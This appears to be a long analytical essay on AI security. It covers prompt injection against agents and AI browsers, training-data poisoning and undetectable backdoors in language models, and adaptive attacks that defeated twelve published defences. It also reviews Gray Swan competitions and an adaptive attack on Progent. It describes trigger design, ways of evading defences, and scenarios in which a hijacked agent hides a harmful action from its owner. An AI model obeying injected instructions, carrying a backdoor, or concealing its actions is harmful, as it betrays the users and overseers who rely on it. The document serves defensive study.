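### Agents, browsers and military models

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of prompt injection, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). He thought it threatened any AI that might encounter untrusted training data or input. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026), which he co-wrote, adds that the term "prompt injection" makes the danger sound like a single flaw. It compares these attacks to malware, which gets into a system, gains privileges, persists and spreads before it does its damage.

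Not everyone who accepts this diagnosis concludes that building agents should wait. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) quotes the same passage from Schneier and recommends small steps that people can control and review. That suits a programmer who reads each change before accepting it, but it is less useful for an email assistant, which someone may have bought so they wouldn't have to read their email.

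In December 2025 analysts at the advisory firm Gartner told companies' security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. In these browsers, an agent reads web pages and acts on them for the user. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the analysts worried about indirect prompt injection and about agents giving passwords to phishing sites. They also expected agents to make expensive mistakes when buying things, and employees to have the browser complete their security training.

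Gartner meant the block to last until companies could manage the risks. In Anthropic's later browsing test, no attack got past a trained model with two added safeguards. Evidence like this could justify lifting the block for low-stakes work, but it doesn't show whether an agent will order the wrong thing when no attacker is involved.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) apply the argument to commercial models that armed forces use for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. They think it may be impossible to make these models secure enough for military use, mainly because their origins can't be fully traced. Builders of safety-critical systems document every component and every stage of development to show that nobody has compromised the result. The developer of a commercial model can't do this for billions of web pages, or for all the people who write example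 answers and rate the model's outputs, some of whom could be working for an adversary.

Armed forces could train their own models on data they control. Khlaaf and colleagues raise this option but concede that such models would still make mistakes, and that attackers could still extract information by observing the models' outputs. Their claim that attackers could always construct attacks that transfer across all existing models now looks too strong. Gray Swan's attacks were chosen because they worked on several models, yet they succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2 per cent of the time on the first attempt. However, better training doesn't make the training data any easier to trace.

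### How poisoned text plants a backdoor

The best technical support for the fourth view is that a buyer may be unable to tell, by examining a finished model, whether someone has tampered with it. If the buyer could tell, traceability would matter less.

Suppose an attacker publishes documents in which the same kind of text always follows a rare phrase, and the documents end up in a model's training data. Training on each one adjusts the model's weights to make that kind of text more likely after the phrase. Because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, training on the clean documents does little to undo this. The model behaves normally on text without the phrase, so it passes ordinary tests.

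A buyer can't find the trigger by trying every possible one. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible triggers. At a million tries a second, testing them all would take about 32 years.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could get material into the datasets developers were using. These datasets were lists of links, and some of the linked domains had expired. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01 per cent of either of two popular image datasets. They also noticed that Wikipedia's snapshots for bulk download followed a predictable schedule. An attacker could edit a page just before the snapshot, and the copy would keep the edit even if volunteers reverted it minutes later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of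 Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text this way.

Researchers still mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment used 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the assumption was right, larger models would be harder to poison because they are trained on more data.

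### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published evidence that the assumption was wrong. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half, which were all in the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

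The backdoor was harmless. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without training the model further. Their measure was perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next. Text with a perplexity of 200 is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 200 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents it rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 the attack failed.

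Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution from the extra text.

The pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complied with them whenever the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data in that stage from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference.

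None of these experiments attacked a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was small by current standards, and a complicated behaviour, such as leaking files only in certain circumstances, might take more documents to teach. The attacker would also need to get past the developer's filters, which could probably catch pages of random tokens but would have more trouble with fluent text.

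Reading samples of the data wouldn't help much. If a dataset has 200 million documents and the developer's staff read a random million of them, they can expect to see one or two of the 250, and they would still have to recognise them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest company that trains a model has much more control over the result than a stranger who posts documents on the web. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on applications the bank has kept back for testing. But the company has a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

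Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company takes an honest model *h* and delivers this one instead:

*h*′(*x*) = the opposite of *h*(*x*), if part of *x* is a valid signature on the rest;
*h*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*), otherwise.

The signature can be stored in the least significant digits of the input. A photograph with 10,000 pixels has plenty of room for a 512-bit signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which *h* and *h*′ differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help the bank make a new one.

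If the bank has the weights, it might look inside the model and notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction withstands that kind of inspection, but it works only for simpler models. In one of these, called random Fourier features, the training program first draws random vectors *g*ᵢ and random numbers *b*ᵢ, and uses them to turn each input into a set of features:

φᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)).

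It then learns a weight *w*ᵢ for each feature, and the model approves the loan if Σ*w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*) is positive. A dishonest company can run this program faithfully on the correct data and cheat only when it draws the vectors. It picks a small secret vector *s* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ·*s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an application then shifts the angle in every cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum, so a refusal becomes an approval.

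The vectors look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know *s*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can tell the difference, even with the complete model and all the training data, provided that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption, but neither proof covers language models.

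The theorem also limits what anyone can learn by testing a model for adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced models that nobody could fool with small changes to the input. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, they could deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test would distinguish it from one trained without the backdoor.

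Buyers have some options that don't require finding the backdoor. They can supply the random numbers themselves and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed program on them. This takes a lot of computation, and it works only if the buyer already knows which program to run. Buyers can also add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, but they need to know how much the attacker changes the input. Training the model a little further may not help, because the signature backdoor can be built to survive it.

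### Whether the cryptography still holds

The customer who copied a spam filter found its weights by solving exact linear equations. Learning With Errors, or LWE, is the problem of solving such equations when each contains a small random error and the arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. The errors make the problem extremely hard, and much recent cryptography depends on that difficulty. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) connects LWE to the problem behind the undetectable backdoors, so an efficient way of finding those backdoors would probably also solve LWE.

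LWE belongs to a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new attacks on some of these problems, found by an internal Claude model. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the main attack exploits the special algebraic structure that some systems use for efficiency. The standard form of LWE lacks this structure, and even against systems that have it, the attack gains an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use.

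The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the results early, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The assessment reports that Anthropic found no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured ones. Some of the other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG does not discuss Continuous LWE, but that assumption seems to stand, given its link to ordinary LWE.

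The signature construction works as long as one secure signature scheme exists. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the companies said these weaknesses did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which include a signature scheme that a dishonest trainer could use.

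### Finding and removing the backdoors people actually plant

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this kind of secrecy is impossible for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker has to teach the model a rule for recognising the trigger. If the model can learn that rule from *m* labelled examples, a defender with *m* such examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

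Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a simple secret, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When it depended on a problem closely related to LWE, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. This result is reassuring about attackers who can only post documents on the web. But the defender needs examples labelled as triggers, and a firm that has just downloaded a model has none.

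Other methods try to find a trigger from scratch. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic from the weights without running the model. The statistic identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. In eight models trained to evade the scan, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked first in at least one part of each model. A better scan might recover it, but an attacker could then train a model to evade that scan too.

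A user without access to a model's weights can look for backdoors by repeatedly feeding the model's answers back to it as prompts and watching for strange output. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) found backdoors in five of six models this way. A single starting prompt had only a 19.2 per cent chance of working. If the prompts were independent, at least one of twenty would work with probability 1 − 0.808²⁰, or about 99 per cent. But the method missed the sixth model completely, so the prompts were evidently not independent.

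Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. It has the model generate text, looks for fragments of poisoned documents and works out the likely trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, but may miss triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor that responds to any expression of obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

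Attackers can use many other triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is scattered across a conversation, and one that activates when a customer trains the model further. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that most detectors assume a narrow, explicit trigger and do badly when the hidden behaviour is something like misinformation.

It may be easier to catch the model as it starts to misbehave. In one set of deliberately backdoored models, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker who knew about such a classifier could train the backdoor to avoid it.

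A backdoor can sometimes be removed without finding its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language on a trigger and found that suppressing certain internal features could stop the switch. But the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so deleting them could leave the backdoor working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the hidden behaviour, which gives a tester more chances to find it by accident.

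A buyer who uses several of these methods will probably catch a crude backdoor. If they find nothing, they have learned rather little about whether a skilled and dishonest trainer hid a backdoor in the model, which is the risk that matters for high-stakes jobs.

### Compared with what?

Critics of this view reply that people can be deceived too. Fraudsters talk clerks into sending money every day, yet companies still employ clerks. Ordinary software can't be fully trusted either. Companies kept using compilers after Ken Thompson described one in 1984 that secretly inserted a backdoor into the programs it built, including new versions of itself, while its source code looked clean.

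This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect security, but a single attack can fool every copy of a model, which is less likely with people. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a human assistant, and a fraudster sends all the assistants an email that has an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling each one. The fraudster robs about 100 customers. Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and 1 per cent of fraudulent emails fool it. The fraudster can try a few hundred emails on a private copy, find one that works and send it to everyone. The failure rate is still 1 per cent, but the fraudster may rob nearly all the customers.

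Refusing to use AI can also cause harm. If a hospital has nobody to read scans overnight, a fallible model may be better than waiting until morning. Network defenders who refuse AI will still face attackers who use it. A ban can fail in practice. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls Gartner's advice futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. An employee who installs a forbidden browser at home may be harder to protect than one who uses an approved browser at work. This is a reason to offer people a safer alternative, but it is a much weaker reason for a power station or a weapons system, where management decides what gets installed.

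The most useful reply to this view is that designers can often narrow a job until the remaining risk is tolerable. They can judge that risk by assuming that an attacker writes all of the model's outputs and asking what the worst outcome would be, so they don't have to estimate how often the model will fail. If the worst outcome is tolerable, the job is safe to give to a model, even one with an undetectable backdoor.

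Many uses pass this test. A hijacked spam filter lets some fraudulent mail through and sends some genuine mail to the spam folder, where its owner can look for it. A model that only compares the plumber's invoice with the plumber's website can cost the owner the difference on one bill. The email assistant fails the test if it can read the account number and contact any server, but may pass if ordinary code fixes its plan in advance and restricts where it can send things.

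Human review helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to notice a mistake. If a radiologist reads every scan within the hour, a model can safely choose the order for most patients, though perhaps not for someone having a stroke. A pharmacist who approves hundreds of computer-generated doses a day and has no independent way to check them adds much less protection.

The case for waiting is strongest where the model's output takes effect quickly, nobody can reverse it and no simpler mechanism can limit it. A model that controls part of a power grid might be acceptable if separate equipment physically blocks dangerous commands. If the grid's engineers can't specify which commands are dangerous, they can't build that equipment, and they shouldn't connect the model.

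## Whether defences hold against attackers who study them

For most jobs, which are less dangerous than running a power grid, the choice between trusting a trained model and restricting the system around it depends largely on how well each defence holds up against attackers who adapt to it. Most published attack success rates don't measure this, because researchers usually take attacks that worked on earlier systems, run them against a new defence and count how many still succeed.

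Suppose the firm that sells the email assistant collects 1,000 malicious emails and finds that 990 of them contain at least one of twenty phrases. It blocks those phrases, tests the assistant on the same 1,000 emails and reports that at most 1 per cent of attacks succeed. An attacker whose email gets blocked can reword it in a minute. The test doesn't show whether the reworded email would succeed, because it was written after the firm collected its 1,000.

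Let *W*(*a*, *D*) be the chance that attack *a* works against defence *D*. The firm measured

average over *a* in *S* of *W*(*a*, *D*),

where *S* is its fixed collection. An attacker with time to experiment gets something closer to

max over *a* in *B* of *W*(*a*, *D*),

where *B* contains every attack they could find with the time and money they have. Developers who have seen *S* can adjust *D* until the average is almost zero and leave the maximum where it was. With the phrase filter, the average is about 1 per cent and the maximum could be close to 100.

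Fixed tests are still worth running because they take little effort, they show when a new version has lost an old protection, and many real attackers copy attacks that have worked before.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for both fixed and newly generated attacks on Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection planted the same message, written to look as if it came from the user, in 949 agent sessions. Beam carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1 per cent of them, and a short standing instruction to ignore commands in tool results cut that to 0.3 per cent. Gray Swan attacked Beam with Shade, a program that searches for new attacks and gets up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but Shade found a successful attack in most scenarios. Reflection warns that its own figures cover only the one fixed message.

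### The image defences of 2018

Defences for image classifiers had already failed against attackers who studied them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine such defences, all meant to withstand white-box attacks, from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly.

These seven defences made gradients useless to the attacker, which does not by itself make the classifier hard to fool. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before classifying a picture. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, because both values round to 0.5. The computed gradient is zero, so a standard attack that follows the gradient stops at once, and the defence looks excellent in the test. But a change from 0.549 to 0.551 moves the rounded value by a tenth, so small changes can still fool the classifier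 if the attacker knows where to make them. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, which gives a good enough direction for the attack, and then checked the results against the real defence.

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that survived. Other researchers learned to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but not always thoroughly. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen more published defences, even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

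### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences that protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

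The paper's attacks all follow the same loop. An attacker proposes some attacks, runs them against the defence, scores the results and uses the best ones to shape the next batch. In the search method, a language model writes variations on the most successful attempts. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it proposes better attacks. Gradient methods calculate which fragments of text to swap, but they are less reliable on text than on images because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. People can run the loop too, and more than 500 did so in an online competition.

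The table gives the result of the most successful automated attack on each defence. The attackers had large computing budgets and were not limited to a few attempts. The tests differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| What the defence does | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds markers or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
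| Adds a computed instruction against jailbreaks | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check for injections | Data Sentinel | Evaded in every case |
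| Runs a hidden check for injections | MELON | 95% |

The successful attacks often made a defence's central idea irrelevant. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the untrusted content so that the model keeps following it. One attack presented the malicious action as a step the owner's request required, so repeating the request didn't help. Attacks on the trained models mostly imitated messages from the system. The detectors missed text that looked like an ordinary office note, and a detector strict enough to catch it would also have blocked many real ones.

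MELON is a defence that works less well when attackers know its design. It runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the owner's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the untrusted content probably caused it. Attackers who didn't know the design succeeded 76 per cent of the time, by luck and persistence. Those who knew it wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Cryptographers have assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs's work in 1883 that the enemy knows how the system works, which seems sensible for AI products that anyone can buy.

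Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break these defences, not how much effort that would take. Their results are therefore less decisive for a firm that mainly wants to stop lazy attackers, and they accept that detectors are useful for that. The results are also weaker evidence against the newest forms of training, because the three trained defences had relied on attacks prepared beforehand, an approach that had already failed for images. OpenAI's GPT-Red kept changing its attacks as its targets learned, so models trained against it should be harder to break with new attacks.

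When people and the search program attacked the same defences in one part of the study, the program succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The comparison favoured the people because there were several hundred of them and only one program, and GPT-Red has since done far better than human participants. A small firm that could never have hired 500 attackers may soon be able to use such a program to test its assistant about as thoroughly, though criminals will have similar programs.

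### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Anthropic published a chart of attack success rates when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, attacks on the model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63.0 per cent within a hundred. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had higher rates of 12.5, 60.7 and 92.0 per cent.

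The figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark covering agents that use tools, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly call it a coding test. In a separate coding test, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 0.3 per cent for one attempt and 10.0 per cent within 200.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of working, the attacker would have a 38 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and a 99 per cent chance within a hundred (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured success rate is close to this for ten attempts but far below it for a hundred. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

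A simple model fits surprisingly well. Suppose attacks never work in 37 per cent of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.46 per cent chance in the rest. The chance of success within *n* attempts is then

0.63 × (1 − 0.9254ⁿ).

| Attempts | Measured | All scenarios equally hard | 37% of scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

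Other mixtures would also fit the three numbers, so the share of immune scenarios may not be exactly 37 per cent. But this mixture shows why the average is a poor guide for both attackers and developers. On these assumptions, an attacker who has failed fifty times in one scenario can be about 97 per cent sure that it is immune, and should move to another. A developer who learns which scenarios are weak can withdraw a tool there without changing the rest of the product.

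"Immune" is also too strong a word, because the benchmark's hundred attempts were all drawn from a fixed set of attacks that Gray Swan had already collected. An attacker who studied each failure and wrote new attacks might succeed in some of the remaining scenarios.

But the 63.0 per cent figure may overstate the danger from untrusted content, because Gray Swan's full benchmark included jailbreaks and other attacks by the user, which raised success rates for every model. In its next system card, Anthropic counted only indirect prompt injections and corrected some grading errors. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 within a hundred attempts was then 16.5 per cent, across 19 scenarios.

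Willison concluded from the original chart that developers should keep designing applications as if a motivated attacker will eventually trick the model. The corrected figure doesn't weaken that conclusion much, because an attacker who can get into one scenario in six still has many opportunities. But the correction would matter a lot to a firm estimating its losses.

### The same model against a better attacker

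Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, seemed almost invulnerable to Shade's attacks when writing software, but rather weak when operating a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The table gives Anthropic's results with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The figures for 200 attempts are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Test | Opus 4.5, 1 attempt | Opus 4.5, 200 attempts | Opus 4.6, 1 attempt | Opus 4.6, 200 attempts |
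|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, original attacker | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.8% | 78.6% |

The coding and computer-use results came from different attackers, so comparing them doesn't establish that narrow, constrained settings are safer, though that may be true. VentureBeat draws that conclusion because it treats the results as the same attack in two environments. Opus 4.5 had failed in none of the computer-use scenarios, so Anthropic and Gray Swan built a stronger attacker for that test, and the same model then failed in 78.6 per cent of them. It failed in none of the coding scenarios, but the table doesn't show whether the model had become very robust at coding or the attacker used there had become too weak to test it. The newer Opus 5 later failed in about a third of coding scenarios,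 which makes the second explanation more plausible.

Something similar happened with web browsing. Anthropic first reported that attackers with ten attempts hijacked Opus 4.6 without safeguards in 2 to 3 per cent of 389 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, gives 80.41 per cent for the same model, also without safeguards. The later test used different scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better attacks, but they are the obvious explanation for the increase.

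These reversals make a reported attack success rate of zero hard to interpret, but they don't show that training is useless. When two models face the same attacker, the newer one usually does better. In computer use, single attack attempts succeeded 0.43 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 17.8 per cent against Opus 4.6. That reduction of about forty-fold is valuable even if future attackers reverse some of it.

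With added safeguards switched on, the stronger attacker still succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 57.1 per cent of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts. The percentages with and without safeguards match a test of only 14 scenarios, so the safeguards apparently reduced the number in which the attacker succeeded from 11 to 8.

Anthropic published attack success rates by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, neither OpenAI nor Google was reporting these rates in early 2026. OpenAI has since started reporting them.

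### 272,000 attempts by the public

Developers choose the attackers in their own tests, but a public competition lets outsiders try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that Gray Swan ran for three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes and backing from AISI and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2 per cent).

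Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the participant write one piece of content the agent would read. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios the agent also had to conceal the action in its final answer, because an owner who sees a strange action there may be able to undo it. In one example, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

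The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, after about 12,000 attempts. They found at least one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. About one in 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded throughout. Participants didn't run out of ideas, but they never found a trick that defeated the model every time. This is consistent with the levelling off in Gray Swan's benchmark, because participants could move to easier scenarios whenever they liked.

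Attacks that worked on strong models usually worked on weak ones too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded. None of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look safe whether or not it is. An attacker would do better to develop attacks on the strongest model available and reuse them on others. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

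Even a successful attack didn't always work again on the same model. Because results vary randomly, an attacker who has learned nothing new can sometimes succeed by resending a failed email unchanged.

These results also give some support to people who favour training. Models' scores on difficult science questions correlated only weakly with their resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent of the time against Kimi. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than the model's general ability, so developers can probably improve resistance without waiting for a more capable model.

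Participants knew more than most real attackers. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they got only one turn in each conversation, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for one-turn attacks, not a forecast of how often real products will fail.

Gray Swan has held five more rounds since, one early in 2026 and others in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection. Developers now quote results from attacks collected this way, as Anthropic did for Opus 5. Those results also measure resistance to a fixed set of attacks, though a much harder set than most.

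Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest, with larger prizes, in which participants attack production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. This contest should be more informative about complete products, since a participant who can't fool the model may be able to exploit the software around it.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

Advocates of restricting the system can point out that the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues broke used prompts, trained models or detectors, all of which depend on a model recognising or resisting hostile text. CaMeL and Progent use ordinary code to decide which tool calls to allow, and an attacker cannot persuade that code with any wording. But their good results, like those of the broken defences, came mostly from tests using fixed attacks.

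Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried to attack Progent adaptively, targeting its most vulnerable part, the language model that proposes new rules as the task develops. Their injection made the malicious action look like a routine step that someone had already approved, so that the model might write a rule allowing it. Both the agent and the rule-writing model used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. The researchers took eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and paired each task with every attack goal. They allowed one attempt per pair and ran the test three times.

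| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

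Progent held up, and Shi and colleagues, who built it, had found similar attack success rates of about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o. But the adaptive attack did worse on Slack than the standard one, probably because making the request sound routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better in each application, which raises the average success rate from 2.6 to 4.8 per cent. The office tasks also lower every average, because the small model did not follow the injections there even with no defence.

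The three runs agreed closely, which shows that the result is repeatable. But they repeated the same tasks with almost no randomness, so they don't show whether it would hold for other tasks or a more capable agent. A better model might write safer rules, but it might also be better at carrying out a complicated attack once deceived. The one handwritten template is also a very small part of what an attacker could try. Nasr and colleagues ran thousands of variations against some defences before breaking them.

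In this test, the agent completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks with Progent as without it, and made about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. Shi and colleagues had found a much smaller drop in task completion with stronger models, so the drop may depend heavily on which model writes the rules.

Two other attacks worked much better than this template, and neither defeated the code that checks tool calls. Choi and colleagues gave agents false data, and Fei and colleagues got the attacker's account number into a conversation summary. An adaptive attacker with a larger budget would probably spend most of it on corrupting what the rules depend on.

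### A test that could decide between them

Narisetty and colleagues describe what a serious test would involve. Attackers would know the policy and could search for effective wording, disguise where data came from, persuade the owner to approve something, or leak secrets through side channels. They would attack Progent, CaMeL and similar systems on all 97 AgentDojo tasks and a second benchmark. Testers would record how much work each system still completed and how often it had to ask its owner for permission.

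Settling the argument with those who trust training would also require the same attackers to face a leading trained model with no checker, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts. The attackers should include both people and programs. Results should be reported for each task, because an average could hide one on which the defence fails every time.

If the attackers eventually hijack the trained model in a third of scenarios, while the restricted system never takes a forbidden action and completes nearly as many tasks, that would be strong evidence for restricting the system. If the trained model resists just as well and completes far more tasks, most firms could reasonably prefer training, at least where one failure wouldn't ruin them. The attackers might instead do damage through actions the rules allow, such as paying a false invoice from an approved supplier. Better rules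 or a more robust model might help a little, but the task itself may give strangers too much influence.

A clear failure in such a test would be stronger evidence than a clear success, because one working attack proves that a defence can fail, while a cleverer attacker might still succeed after ten thousand failed attempts. Where a defence comes with a proof, as Dongol's fence does, testers should spend less time on the wording of emails and more on checking whether the product meets the proof's assumptions.

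## What has caused breaches of real systems

Participants in Gray Swan's competitions could attack only by writing something for a model to read. Real attackers can also steal a password, buy an advertisement or trick an employee, and they tend to choose whatever is easiest. Their choices are evidence of which faults do the most harm, provided that demonstrations are counted separately from breaches.

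In July 2026, by Constantin's count, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days. One of the four was the forged click in Claude for Chrome. Research findings like these are good evidence that an attack is possible, but weak evidence that attackers are using it.

### EchoLeak

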